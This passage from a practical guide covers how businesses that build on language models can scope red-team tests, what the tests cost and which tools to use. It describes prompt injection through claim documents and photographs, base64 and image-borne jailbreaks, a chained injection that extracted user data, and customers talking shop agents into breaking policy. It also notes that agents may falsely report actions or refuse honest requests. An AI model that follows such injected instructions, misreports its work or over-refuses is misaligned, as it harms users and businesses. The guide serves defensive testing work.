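Williams and colleagues consider model developers a sensible starting point for regulation because developers generally have the resources to reduce risks. But they worry that companies fine-tuning a model can undo the benefits, deliberately or by accident.

A modification can also increase risk by making a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues (2023) on techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools. Most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A developer may therefore assess the safety of a weaker system than the one a customer eventually uses.

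Governments could place duties directly on those who modify models, for example by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities. This would be difficult because the companies involved are numerous and varied. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models, which lets customers modify them, was used by more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 and more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Many downstream companies have no access to the model's internals, so they may not notice that they have weakened a safeguard. Testing rules would also burden small firms the most.

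Alternatively, governments could require the original developers to prevent dangerous modifications. This would involve far fewer companies, but a developer can't foresee everything its customers will do, and it might forbid harmless changes to protect itself. If the developer's restrictions failed, a regulator might have no power over the company that made the dangerous change. Governments could also leave the rules as they are, publish voluntary guidance and clarify who is liable for damage, though this might not be enough.

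Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both model developers and downstream companies, and covering downstream risks in any regulation of model developers. They would place direct duties on downstream companies only where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The case for direct duties depends on how much harm modifications cause, and the researchers acknowledge that verified examples are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that harm may be hard to trace to a modification, but it may also be rare. Either way, the lack of evidence is a good reason to hold off on broad duties for now.

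Williams and colleagues' argument doesn't support compulsory red teaming for every organisation that uses AI, because it leaves out companies that use a model unmodified, such as a shop that buys a ready-made chatbot. The boundary is less clear for integrators, because the definition of modification includes software that turns a model into an agent, and one list of examples includes prompting. The insurer's assistant would therefore count as a modification, and the retailer's system prompt might too. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a law would need a narrower definition. They are also concerned mainly with severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The case for testing the insurer's assistant is the risk of fraudulent payments, which their proposal doesn't address.

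### Guidance that integrators can use now

Several governments have published the kind of voluntary guidance that Williams and colleagues recommend. NIST's generative AI profile (2024) suggests actions for managing the technology's risks, and Singapore's starter kit deals specifically with testing applications built on language models. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published a guide to red teaming, and the UK government has a code of practice for the cyber security of AI. None of these documents is legally binding in itself.

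| Document | Intended readers | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Organisations that build or use generative AI | Red teaming for weaknesses such as prompt injection |
| Singapore's starter kit | Businesses with applications built on language models | Tests of the finished application; the 2025 draft covered false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts |
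| Japan's red teaming guide | Organisations that develop or provide systems built on language models | Planning attacks around the system's actual use, then reporting and fixing the weaknesses |
| UK code of practice | Developers and organisations that operate AI systems | Security testing before release and deployment, preferably by independent testers |

Singapore's kit suits the retailer best because the retailer needs to test a finished chatbot, not the underlying model. The insurer can get more from the Japanese guide because the insurer's test attacks have to follow the route from an uploaded document to a payment. Compliance with the whole UK code is voluntary, although the code can easily be mistaken for law because it states that developers and operators "shall" test their systems.

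The US cyber security agency CISA and allied agencies published guidance for organisations that use agents in May 2026. It is also advisory. The insurer should read it before giving its assistant more power, especially because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't cover the assistant's current task.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. The consortium behind it recommends continuous red teaming in a briefing summarised in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*. It also criticises broader frameworks for leaving out technical details, such as how to check the commands an agent sends to its tools. The criticism is fair, but the consortium has an interest in making it.

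Not all of its contributors expect every company to build a large team. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the security company 1Password, suggests continuous adversarial testing for agents with access to sensitive data or live business systems. Standard controls and occasional tests can be enough for agents with less access. Under this approach, the insurer would test its payment assistant far more intensively than an internal tool that suggests meeting times.

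Companies can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. A customer might refuse to buy the insurer's software unless an auditor has checked it against AIUC-1. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford AI research laboratory that contributed to the briefing, says early adopters of technically detailed standards report faster purchasing and easier audits. He also co-founded a company that has published a case study promoting such controls. He acknowledges that nobody has yet done large, long-term studies comparing incident rates at organisations that use these standards with rates at those that rely on broader frameworks. A certificate may therefore help a company win a contract, but there isn't yet good evidence that it makes incidents less likely.

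## Choosing what to test in a narrow application

Laws and voluntary guidance leave an integrator to choose most of its own tests, and it can't rely on a general catalogue of AI risks to choose them. The insurer could send its claims assistant hundreds of prompts about weapons and hate speech without ever testing it with a dishonest repair estimate. The assistant would pass the tests on weapons and hate speech because it can only return a decision and an amount.

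### From a harm to a test

Microsoft's red team works backwards from possible harms because this makes its findings more likely to matter in the real world, although Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that harms are often hard to predict.

The insurer can begin by listing harms in plain words. Its assistant might pay too much, refuse an honest claim, show one claimant's records to another or treat some groups worse than others. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which tests chatbots for public bodies, advise organisations to check such a list with legal, product, technical and compliance staff. The insurer should also consult its claims handlers, who know how people cheat. To keep the list short, Goh and colleagues would list similar risks separately only if they need different remedies.

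The insurer then works out who could cause each harm and how. For every attack, Microsoft's team records the system, the person involved, the steps, the weakness and the impact. The person may be an ordinary user who means no harm. The table shows these details for one harm on the insurer's list, paying too much.

| Who | Route | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest claimant | A hidden instruction in a repair estimate | The model may treat information as a command |
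| Dishonest claimant | A convincing forged receipt | The assistant can't tell whether the repair took place |
| Honest claimant | A blurred photo in which $50 looks like $500 | The model misreads the amount |
| Honest claimant | The same receipt, submitted twice by accident | Nothing checks for duplicates |
| Outside hacker | A malicious file that attacks the upload software | The software is out of date |

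Only the first route is a prompt injection, so if the insurer bought only a prompt injection test, it would learn nothing about the other four. CSET gives a similar warning about software tools for red teaming. A tool that tricks a company's assistant into emailing confidential data won't show how likely the assistant is to damage the company's systems without being attacked.

Next, the insurer can drop any route that the design makes impossible. The obstacle has to be in the software, the permissions or the model's own limits, because a model may not follow an instruction in its system prompt. For example, if the payment system is meant to reject any amount above $500, the testers only need to confirm that it does, rather than look for ways to get the assistant to pay $5,000.

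The model's limits are harder to judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model may follow a harmful instruction written in base64, while a small one may not understand it, so testing the small model for this would probably waste effort. Their examples are from 2024 or earlier, and newer small models may understand more. A tester can check this in a minute by asking the model to decode a harmless sentence. Greater ability can also make a model easier to attack. The larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family generally followed users' instructions better, which may have made them more open to jailbreaks.

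An organisation can also drop a test that conflicts with the application's purpose. Goh and colleagues wouldn't test whether a chatbot that teaches biology refuses medical questions, because it's supposed to discuss medical content.

The remaining routes need ranking by severity and likelihood. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists factors for both. A failure is more severe if it affects health, vulnerable people or connected systems. It is more likely if the application accepts open-ended input, acts without human oversight or produces more output than people can review. A failure may harm someone other than the user, such as a patient whose doctor consults a medical application that makes a mistake.

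By these criteria, the hidden instruction should be near the top of the insurer's list, because the assistant reads free text from strangers and can pay without approval. The accidental duplicate is less serious and easy to prevent with ordinary software. IMDA recommends a small test even for risks that seem minor, so a low rank mostly means a smaller test.

Any such list contains only what somebody has thought of, so the insurer should also give its testers some time to work without a script. A fifth of the total testing time would be a reasonable start, though no research supports that exact share.

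### Old flaws in new products

A flaw in Microsoft's AI video service shows why conventional security belongs on the list. The team scanned the services behind the product and found an outdated version of the video program FFmpeg. An attacker's file could make the product's server fetch information from inside the company's network, which the attacker couldn't reach directly. This attack, called server-side request forgery, doesn't depend on AI. The product's owners installed a secure version of FFmpeg and cut the component off from the network to limit the damage from any other flaw in it.

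The insurer's assistant also opens files from strangers, so its testers should examine the software that reads PDFs and photographs as carefully as the model that interprets them.

Attackers can also combine old and new weaknesses. In another Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the application's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private user data. Testing the model alone would have missed this, because the damage depended on what the application could run and which data it could reach.

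Every type of input needs its own test. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers asked in text, but often complied when they placed the instructions on a picture. Newer models may resist this jailbreak better, but the finding is still a good reason for the insurer to put hostile text in photographs of damaged cars as well as in written estimates.

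The insurer can leave out gradient-based attacks, which take a lot of computation and require access that most commercial systems don't give outsiders. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect real attackers to try simpler methods.

### What 17 organisations chose to test

A pilot in Singapore provides some evidence of how organisations make these choices. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began pairing organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. The applications had to be live or intended for launch, and the firms had to test the whole application, not just its model. Seventeen applications and 16 testing firms took part, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Twelve of the applications were for employees and five for customers or the public.

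Most participants were worried about mistakes. A chart of the risks they prioritised lists inaccuracy for 15 applications, harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the use for nine each, unfair bias for five, and security and inappropriate disclosure of data for only three each.

These numbers don't show that security is a minor concern for an application like the insurer's. A person was involved in the workflow in 12 of the 17 cases, and only three applications used a language model to direct an agent. The insurer's assistant reads strangers' documents and can pay them, so we can't reliably judge its risks from those of a typical participant.

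Some organisations started with a full risk framework and rated each risk in it for their own use. Others started with what mattered to the business and the people affected. Changi Airport and the software company Fourtitude, the two that tested customer chatbots, took the second approach. AI Verify Foundation considers it faster and more pragmatic, but notes that an organisation may have to justify its decisions afterwards. This approach would suit the retailer. The insurer, as a regulated company, could start the same way and then check its list against a framework for omissions.

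Choosing tests took so much of the pilot that little time was left to run them. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours in total, spread over two to four weeks. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". He found it harder to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

The most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 projects, was finding or creating suitable test data. Changi General Hospital had records for testing an application that summarises medical reports, but people had to add new labels to the records before automated testing could begin. Five projects had trouble with access to the application or its speed, and five with confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions. Four lacked a clear view of the steps inside the application, and four struggled to get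 enough time from subject experts. Three reported that the same input didn't always produce the same result.

The organisers didn't ask for the test results, so the pilot shows what companies worried about and what made testing difficult, but not whether they chose the right tests. In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, which the OECD's policy database describes in *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

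### What the application might say

Most integrators do not need to test for dangerous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons. The exceptions are those that fine-tune a model, run it without the developer's filters or build specialist tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may know too little about such subjects to need the test.

Off-task use is worth testing wherever people can type freely, and the check with 50 ordinary requests is enough for a chatbot like the retailer's. IMDA treats off-task use partly as an accuracy problem, because a chatbot that stays on its subject has fewer opportunities to be wrong. Its example is a retail chatbot that explains the refund policy for a television but declines to discuss whether parents should be responsible for their child's crimes. Testers can skip this test for an application that has only a form, once someone has confirmed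 that the server rejects any other input.

The importance of harmful content depends on the audience. Goh and colleagues compare a maker of aerospace parts with a social media company that offers a companion chatbot. The manufacturer may care little about hateful language, but an incorrect technical answer could be dangerous. The social media company might tolerate an occasional invented fact from its chatbot, but not hateful messages to users emotionally attached to it. Local circumstances matter too. Fourtitude's chatbot serves public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, so its testers wrote prompts about the country's religious, cultural and racial sensitivities.

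Public bodies must also consider politics, since a government chatbot that takes sides can damage trust in the public service. Goh and colleagues tested two public-facing chatbots for undesirable content, political content and unqualified medical, legal or other specialist advice. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. The tests revealed risks early enough for the development teams to deal with them before launch. A retailer does not need to test on this scale, but it could also start with plain prompts and then make them harder.

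Microsoft's testers played distressed users, including one who had lost a loved one and others who wanted mental health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. The company is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, because testers need to know which answers are acceptable.

Goh and colleagues point out that a company might want its refund chatbot to decline all questions about self-harm, even if the model's answer would have been safe and sympathetic. That may reduce the company's liability, but a bare refusal could be a bad response to someone in danger. The company should decide in advance how the chatbot will respond, for example by directing the person to a crisis service, and then test whether it does.

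A chatbot that discusses prices, refunds or insurance cover should be tested for false commitments. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, explains that the weakness that leads a general model to invent a historical fact might lead a customer service chatbot to invent a refund policy. A retailer testing such a chatbot should ask about every rule in its policy and include questions that contain a mistaken assumption. For example, a customer who wrongly believes that the shop accepts returns for 60 days may phrase the question so that the easiest answer is yes.

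Domain errors are in scope for any application whose answers people rely on, even if nobody attacks it. An average score can hide the mistakes that matter. A summary of a colonoscopy report might include nearly every important point but give the wrong number of polyps, which could make the whole summary unacceptable. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm SoftServe therefore checked the application's extracted facts and its final recommendation separately. The insurer could likewise check whether the assistant read the right amount from a receipt before checking its decision.

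Refusing too much is also an error. Testers at Changi Airport measured how many of the requests the chatbot refused it should have answered. The equivalent measure for the insurer is the share of honest claims its assistant rejects.

An application that ranks people or decides what they receive needs a test for unfair treatment. IMDA says testers can compare results across groups, or change one detail, such as a name, and see whether the decision changes. In the pilot, the makers of a tool for screening job candidates compared outcomes by sex, by race and by the two combined.

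Showing bias takes a pattern across many outputs, not one example. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator, it wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without stating their gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. The insurer would need to submit many pairs of matching claims. The retailer can skip this test because its chatbot gives everyone the same information and makes no decisions about them.

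### What the application might reveal or do

An application that stores information about more than one person can leak one user's information to another. To test for this, the insurer could invent two claimants, give one a distinctive fact and try to obtain it through the other's claim. Singapore AISI recommends that a test environment reproduce any memory the application keeps from earlier sessions. Without that memory, the insurer's testers could miss a leak that appears only after the assistant has handled several claims.

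Internal applications can leak data too, and IMDA advises running simple leak tests even on them. That advice is a better guide than IMDA's example of an internal medical chatbot, where it suggests that data leaks and hostile prompts could matter less because the public can't reach the chatbot. That may be true of attacks by strangers, but patients still have an interest in which employees can see their records. In the pilot, the testing firm Vulcan tried to get a manufacturer's internal chatbot to reveal its instructions and confidential intellectual property.

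Indirect prompt injection is in scope if the model reads anything an outsider could have written. As with the insurer's repair estimates, the attacker may only want a favourable answer. Checkmate, another participant in the pilot, runs a service that tells people whether a message is a scam. One of its main concerns was that attackers could make the service label a fraudulent message as authentic. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, identified a similar risk that someone could manipulate the software into reporting zero emissions.

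If the application can take actions, its testers should try to make it misuse its tools. Singapore AISI mentions agents that process the wrong refund, exceed their permissions or falsely claim to have done something. Testers therefore have to compare what an agent reports with what changed in the database. They should also check what happens when a tool fails or returns nonsense.

Even without hidden text, a customer can talk an agent into breaking a rule. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop whose AI agent has 33 tools. Another AI model plays the customer and tries to obtain something the shop's policy explicitly prohibits. Only the agent is given the policy. The customer has a plausible story and a series of tactics, such as claiming that the matter is urgent or that another employee has already approved the request, and changes tactics if the agent resists.

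In one scenario, a customer wanted a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address without the required approval. The researchers paired this with an honest customer who wanted the refund on a gift card already in the account. An agent that turns both away is secure but useless, so the researchers gave full credit only to agents that handled both correctly.

The tests covered six models, and the average failure rate was 17.53% higher than with four earlier attack methods. It rose by another 17.01% when the customer first completed an unrelated, honest request in the same conversation. Two defences lowered the rate by only 8.35% to 9.41% on average. These figures include cases where the agent resisted the customer but then didn't complete the legitimate alternative, so they don't measure successful fraud alone. Real customers may also be less persistent than an AI model with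 a list of tactics.

Attackers who know a company's rules may do better than those who don't. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, used a company's policy to plan persuasive attacks on a customer service agent. These worked better than standard jailbreaks or emotional manipulation, and simple defences gave only some protection. Shops normally publish their returns policies, so an attacker could realistically know them. If the chatbot is ever allowed to issue refunds, the retailer should test each rule that could cost it money with a dishonest request and a similar honest one. It should also try some of the dishonest requests after an honest one in the same conversation.

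Runaway cost is in scope if the organisation pays by use and strangers or the agent can increase that use. For example, an agent might retry a failed step indefinitely, or a claimant might upload a document of several thousand pages. Singapore AISI suggests measuring the tokens used and the cost of each successful task alongside accuracy. Testers can set very low limits on spending, file size and number of attempts in a test account, then check that the application stops when it reaches them.

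### Permission and safe conditions

An organisation can authorise attacks on its own application, but not on everything connected to it. The retailer's chatbot may run on a chat supplier's server and send each message to a model developer, so the retailer needs to check the terms of both. Either company may forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards, or allow them only with prior approval. Attacking someone else's server without permission may also be a crime.

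Hostile test messages could get the account suspended, so the tester should first ask the model's provider for permission, describe the planned tests and keep the reply. Using a separate account for testing may also keep a suspension from shutting down the live service, though the provider could suspend both accounts. If the provider refuses, the integrator can still test its own software, permissions and limits, and ordinary questions about its policies shouldn't conflict with anyone's terms.

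The test should be realistic without affecting real customers, and these aims can conflict. Singapore AISI advises testers to reach the application as users do, with the same tools, filters and safeguards, but to isolate the test from live systems. The insurer could test with a copy of its payment system that gives the same responses but records each payment instead of sending money. The test will exaggerate the danger if the copy accepts payments that the real system would reject, and it will miss problems if the copy is stricter.

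Most testers in Singapore's pilot had their own testing platforms but found them difficult to install in the customer's network in the time available. In at least two projects, the customer instead gave the tester access to a staging environment, which is a near-copy of the live system and takes effort to build.

Outsiders need protection from the tests too. Testers should use email addresses, websites and bank accounts that they control, and block all other outgoing connections until someone has a reason to allow one. If a test needs a hostile instruction in a product review, they should plant it in a private copy of the page, which serves the same purpose as the public one. On the public page, real customers could see the instruction and other companies' AI systems could follow it.

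Testing with real customer records can also expose sensitive data. Singapore AISI recommends using as little data as possible and removing identifying details early. CSET advises teams to consider whether a testing tool runs on an outside service, which could expose sensitive data to another company. Invented claims avoid most of this risk, but they may lack the creases, handwriting and odd abbreviations of real ones. The insurer could copy those features from old claims and leave out the names.

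Before testing begins, the organisation should also name someone who can stop it. If testers unexpectedly reach real records or an outside system, they should stop, note what happened and report it. They can show that the access is possible without exploring any further.

### Scope for the retailer, the insurer and the bank

The table applies the procedure to the three applications in their present form. It adds conventional security and evasion to the test areas. Evasion means using valid but misleading input to get a favourable decision.

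| Area | Retailer's chatbot | Insurer's assistant | Bank's fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Skip: the developer tests for it | Skip: claimants receive only a decision and an amount | Skip: the classifier has none |
| Off-task use | Test with 50 ordinary requests | Skip after confirming that the server rejects other requests | Skip: it returns only a score |
| Harmful content | Try a few messages from upset customers | Skip: it doesn't write to claimants | Skip: it writes nothing |
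| False commitments | Test first, against every rule in the returns policy | Skip: it doesn't write to claimants | Skip: it writes nothing |
| Domain errors | Test facts such as opening hours | Test for overpayments and rejected honest claims | Test for missed fraud and blocked honest payments |
| Unfair treatment | Skip: it decides nothing about customers | Test with claims that differ in one personal detail | Compare error rates across groups of customers |
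| Leaks between users | Skip a separate test, but include stored chats in the security test | Test with two invented claimants | Skip a separate test, but check who can see scores and account data |
| Indirect prompt injection | Skip: it reads only the shop's own pages | Test first, in both documents and photographs | Skip: it reads no text |
| Misuse of tools | Skip: it has no tools | Test the amount, recipient and number of payments | Check that staff can quickly release a payment blocked by mistake |
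| Runaway cost | Check the spending cap and message limit | Check limits on file size and number of claims | Skip: each payment needs one short calculation |
| Evasion | Skip: there is no decision to influence | Test with forged and duplicate receipts | Test first, with fraud disguised as normal payments |
| Conventional security | Test the chat software or ask the supplier for results | Test the form, the file-reading software and the payment connection | Test access to the classifier and its data |

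The insurer has the longest list, although its claimants can do less than the retailer's customers, who can type whatever they like. The form removes several conversational risks, but the documents and the power to pay add more serious ones. If the insurer has time for only one adversarial test, it should put hidden instructions in claim documents and trace their effect through to the payment. This would also test any check between the assistant and the payment, whether by an employee or conventional software.

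The bank can ignore most of the list, but the remaining tests require specialist knowledge. A fraud investigator who knows how thieves move money would be more useful to it than a general AI tester with a large collection of jailbreaks.

Each "skip" depends on a fact about the design, and the organisation should write that fact beside the decision. If the retailer later lets its chatbot read product reviews, it has to test for indirect prompt injection. If the insurer lets its assistant write letters explaining its decisions, it has to test for false commitments and harmful content. The insurer would also have to repeat its leak test, because letters give the assistant a new way to reveal one claimant's details to another.

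## Who should do the testing and what it costs

Even the insurer's long list of tests may take only a few weeks of work a year. An organisation can keep a dedicated team for this work, train existing staff to do it, hire an outside firm, offer bounties to hackers, run automated tools or rely on its supplier's evidence. Many will need a combination.

### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | What it finds | What it tends to miss | Independence | When it pays |
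|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated red team | Weaknesses that take long study or recur across products | Harms outside the team's expertise | Moderate, if it doesn't report to the product's manager | Many AI systems, or a few risky ones that change often |
| Trained security or product staff | Business errors and familiar kinds of cheating | Unfamiliar attacks and their own blind spots | Low, if they built the system | A few applications of modest risk |
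| Outside firm | Specialist attacks and problems that insiders overlook | Details of the business, and changes made after the contract ends | Higher, though the client pays and sets the scope | Before a risky launch |
| Bug bounty | Unusual attacks from many different people | Anything the bounty doesn't reward | High for the hackers, but the company judges their reports | Public products whose owners can fix flaws quickly |
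| Automated tools | Known attacks, and old flaws that return after an update | Business rules that nobody has entered | Depends on who owns the tool and who sets it up | Frequent changes |
| Supplier's evidence | Weaknesses in the model or the finished product | The organisation's own documents, tools and permissions | Low, unless an outsider did the tests | Low-risk use of an unmodified product |

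A dedicated team can turn what it learns from one product into tests for the next. Microsoft's team has had many chances to do this over more than 80 operations. A company with a single chatbot doesn't get this benefit because it has no other product to test.

Employing red teamers doesn't guarantee good testing either. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed people in China who red team generative AI or do closely related work (the number of interviews is given as both 15 and 17). More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers found that organisational resistance and inertia made the work less effective, and that some subtle risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release. The sample is small and includes university researchers, but a company that hires a red team and then ignores it could expect similar problems.

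Training existing staff costs less and uses their knowledge of the business. Ren and colleagues cite research by Dominique and colleagues in which prompt templates helped non-experts red team better. They also cite Widder and colleagues, who describe how companies treat AI ethics duties as low-status chores. Testing could be treated the same way if a manager adds it to a full workload, so the manager should take other work away. Staff can gain some independence by testing each other's products.

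Ofcom considers outside testers particularly useful when a harm requires specialist knowledge, when a company is small or lacks expertise, or when it wants a more open exercise. Many companies already have an outside security supplier they could ask. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), 64% of small businesses and 70% of medium-sized ones had one, compared with 42% of large businesses. But a supplier that is good at testing networks may never have attacked an AI application, so the client should ask for examples of that work.

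A bug bounty pays people for each weakness they find. Snap ran its bounty through HackerOne and gave hackers about a hundred descriptions of images to try to produce, all based on content its rules prohibited. This made the results easier to judge, but hackers had little reason to look for anything else. A company running a bounty also has to check the reports, discard duplicates and fix the flaws. The retailer would probably spend more time on this than on doing its own testing of the chatbot.

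Relying on the supplier's evidence is the cheapest option because the supplier has already done the testing. That can be enough for a company whose staff use a finished product to draft letters, but not for the insurer, whose payment rules the supplier has never seen.

### What one exercise costs

Ofcom estimated the work involved in a company's first red-team exercise. It imagined a large social media service, used mostly by children, that wants to add a chatbot that generates text and images. The exercise covers only one harm, content that promotes eating disorders. The team writes some prompts by hand and uses a language model to vary them until it has 10,000.

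| Stage | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assemble the team | 10 |
| Set the objectives and scope | 12 |
| Develop scenarios | 21 |
| Run the attacks, using automated tools | 55 |
| Analyse the results | 30 |
| Write the report | 15 |
| **Total** | **143** |

The exercise takes 12 people: an AI specialist, a specialist in the harm being tested and ten technologists. Nine of the technologists work only on the attacks, for five days each. More than 60% of the time goes into planning, analysis and writing, so a faster attack tool would speed up less than 40% of the work.

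If a full-time employee works 220 days a year, the exercise takes about 0.65 of a person-year. A team of three would need between four and five such exercises a year to fill its 660 working days. Each exercise would also take longer, at about 48 working days, because the team couldn't have ten technologists running attacks at the same time.

This result depends heavily on the size of the exercise. Many projects in Singapore's 2025 pilot took 50 to 100 hours, or roughly 6 to 13 eight-hour days. At 100 hours each, a team of three would need more than 50 projects a year to stay fully occupied. Testing ten simple chatbots once a year wouldn't fill one full-time job.

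Repeat tests can change the result in either direction. Ofcom expects costs to fall when a service repeats an exercise or gains experience, but doesn't say by how much. If each repeat takes half as long as the first test, the children's service would need about 358 person-days to test for eating disorder content once and repeat the test three times that year. Two harms on the same schedule would need 715, which is more than a team of three can supply. A single risky product that changes every few months could justify a dedicated team, even though each repeat takes less time than the first test.

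The estimate leaves out computing and the cost of fixing what the team finds. Ofcom thinks the extra computing cost will be insignificant for most services because they can reuse existing equipment, but it could be higher for small companies that can't. The cost of fixes depends on the findings. A new filter may be cheap, but redesigning how an assistant pays claims could cost more than the test.

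Ofcom does not give a total cost. At $100 an hour, roughly what OpenAI reportedly paid its outside experts on GPT-4, 143 eight-hour days would cost about $114,000. The actual cost would depend on local wages, and technologists may earn less than those experts.

For most businesses, a test costing tens of thousands of pounds would be a poor investment on financial grounds alone. DSIT and the Home Office report that businesses that had suffered a cyber breach or attack typically put the cost of their most disruptive one at £0. The top 5% of cases cost at least £4,000, or at least £10,000 among medium-sized and large businesses. These figures are the businesses' own estimates for breaches of all kinds, and the survey can't measure rare disasters well. They also leave out harm to other people, which is the main reason to test a children's chatbot. But they suggest that a small shop should start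 with a test that costs hundreds of pounds.

### The scale at which model developers work

The large numbers of testers that model developers have reported can mislead deployers about what they need. In one early example collected by Ofcom, Meta used 350 people to red team Llama 2, a model released in 2023, but only about 20 were on its internal team. The rest included outside experts and contract workers.

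OpenAI invited outside experts to red-team GPT-4. Ofcom puts their number at 50, and the Frontier Model Forum puts it at 41. Ofcom reports that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the work over six months. Fifty experts would therefore contribute 500 to 2,000 hours in total, giving OpenAI a wide range of knowledge for about 0.3 to 1.1 years of one full-time specialist's work.

Developers still use outside testers alongside their own staff, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A general-purpose model needs testers from many fields, but a virologist or a child-safety expert would have nothing to test in the bank's classifier.

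### People and automated tools compared

Automation is better at producing large numbers of attacks. Ofcom reports that Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 crowdworkers, whom it paid $15 to $20 an hour, but a language model can write thousands of variations quickly. Ofcom also cites a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, in which prompts written by language models compared well with human ones for diversity and complexity.

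Human testers can more easily follow up an unexpected result. If a tester notices that requests beginning "tell me a story about" often get past a filter, they can spend the rest of the day trying similar requests. Human testers can also bring local knowledge. The safety company ActiveFence had experts write more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages, including Bengali hate speech that used the phrases of a particular nationalist movement. A team that only translated English prompts would probably have missed those phrases.

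This evidence dates from 2024 or earlier. Automated attackers, such as the artificial customer in TACT-Bench, have since become more adaptable, so the ability to change course no longer distinguishes human testers from automated ones as clearly as it did. But a person still has to decide which of the shop's rules the artificial customer should try to break.

Both people and machines make mistakes when marking the answers. According to Ofcom's summary, OpenAI's research found that automated classifiers labelled content about as well as minimally trained human moderators, but worse than experienced ones. In Ofcom's own study, one popular tool misclassified 87% of the genuine hate speech it was given. Another developer's classifiers labelled belly buttons as sexual content. A tester told Ofcom that people often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing material. An organisation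 that marks its tests automatically should therefore have a person check a sample, including some answers that the tool passed.

Automation is most useful for repeating tests. An expert quoted in IANS Research's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) says that red teaming a company's internal generative AI takes a lot of custom work to be useful. He recommends automating that work so that it runs at every deployment, as ordinary code tests do. The insurer could pay people once to discover that a sentence in a repair estimate raises a payment, then add that document to a set that software resubmits after every update to check whether the flaw has returned.

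Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, which makes failures hard to reproduce. In SecurityWeek's *Red Teaming AI*, Matt Honea, the security chief of Hippocratic AI, advises organisations to log the exact settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Without that record, a developer may be unable to tell whether a fix worked or the model just happened to answer differently.

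### What the tools cost

An organisation can start automated testing without paying for a licence. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools and six commercial platforms. The open-source tools include NVIDIA's Garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and Promptfoo, which tests applications built on language models.

According to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*, the free Community version allows 10,000 probes a month, and larger customers have to ask for a quote. A probe is a single request to the system under test. The free limit would just cover the 10,000 prompts in Ofcom's example if each needed only one request, but it would cover only 1,000 attacks if each were a conversation of ten messages. The organisation must also pay for its application's answers and for the time of someone who can set up the tool and interpret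 the results.

In January 2026, SplxAI's *Pricing* page offered a free trial with 110 credits and two types of test, and a paid plan with 2,000 credits a month. SplxAI calls each type of test a probe, so a buyer can't compare its probes with Promptfoo's. Confident AI includes its red-teaming module only in its Enterprise plan, which has no fixed price. Agent Security Index found published prices for only one of the six commercial platforms, Enkrypt AI, whose plans cost $149 and $1,499 a month. Directory prices can go out of date, so buyers should confirm them with the company.

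Even the more expensive of the two Enkrypt plans would cost the insurer about $18,000 a year, probably less than an employee. The subscription includes prepared attacks, but it doesn't replace an employee, because the insurer still needs someone who knows how a dishonest garage writes an invoice.

ASAPP, an integrator whose AI agents handle conversations with other companies' customers, has built its testing around the tool Promptfoo. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* reports that the company uses it to test continuously for more than 50 types of vulnerability, including hostile instructions in documents, leaks between customers' sessions and unauthorised promises. Automated graders mark the answers, and ASAPP records the attack success rate for each model update.

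This is a sensible use of automation, because ASAPP serves many companies and every update could affect all of them. ASAPP can also spread the set-up cost over its customers. But the account comes from ASAPP and includes no attack success rates, so it shows how the company tests but not how well its products resist attack. ASAPP's security chief, Khash Kiani, says buyers need more than a vendor's word. If ASAPP measured and reported its own success rate, buyers would still be relying on its word unless they could see the method or have someone repeat part of the test.

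A company that buys from ASAPP should also check that the tests include its own policies. Otherwise an automated search for unauthorised promises may catch an agent that offers a free flight but miss one that misstates the returns period.

### When a model developer owns the testing tool

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating AI agents. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI. A company can therefore get its model, its platform for building agents and its tool for testing them all from OpenAI.

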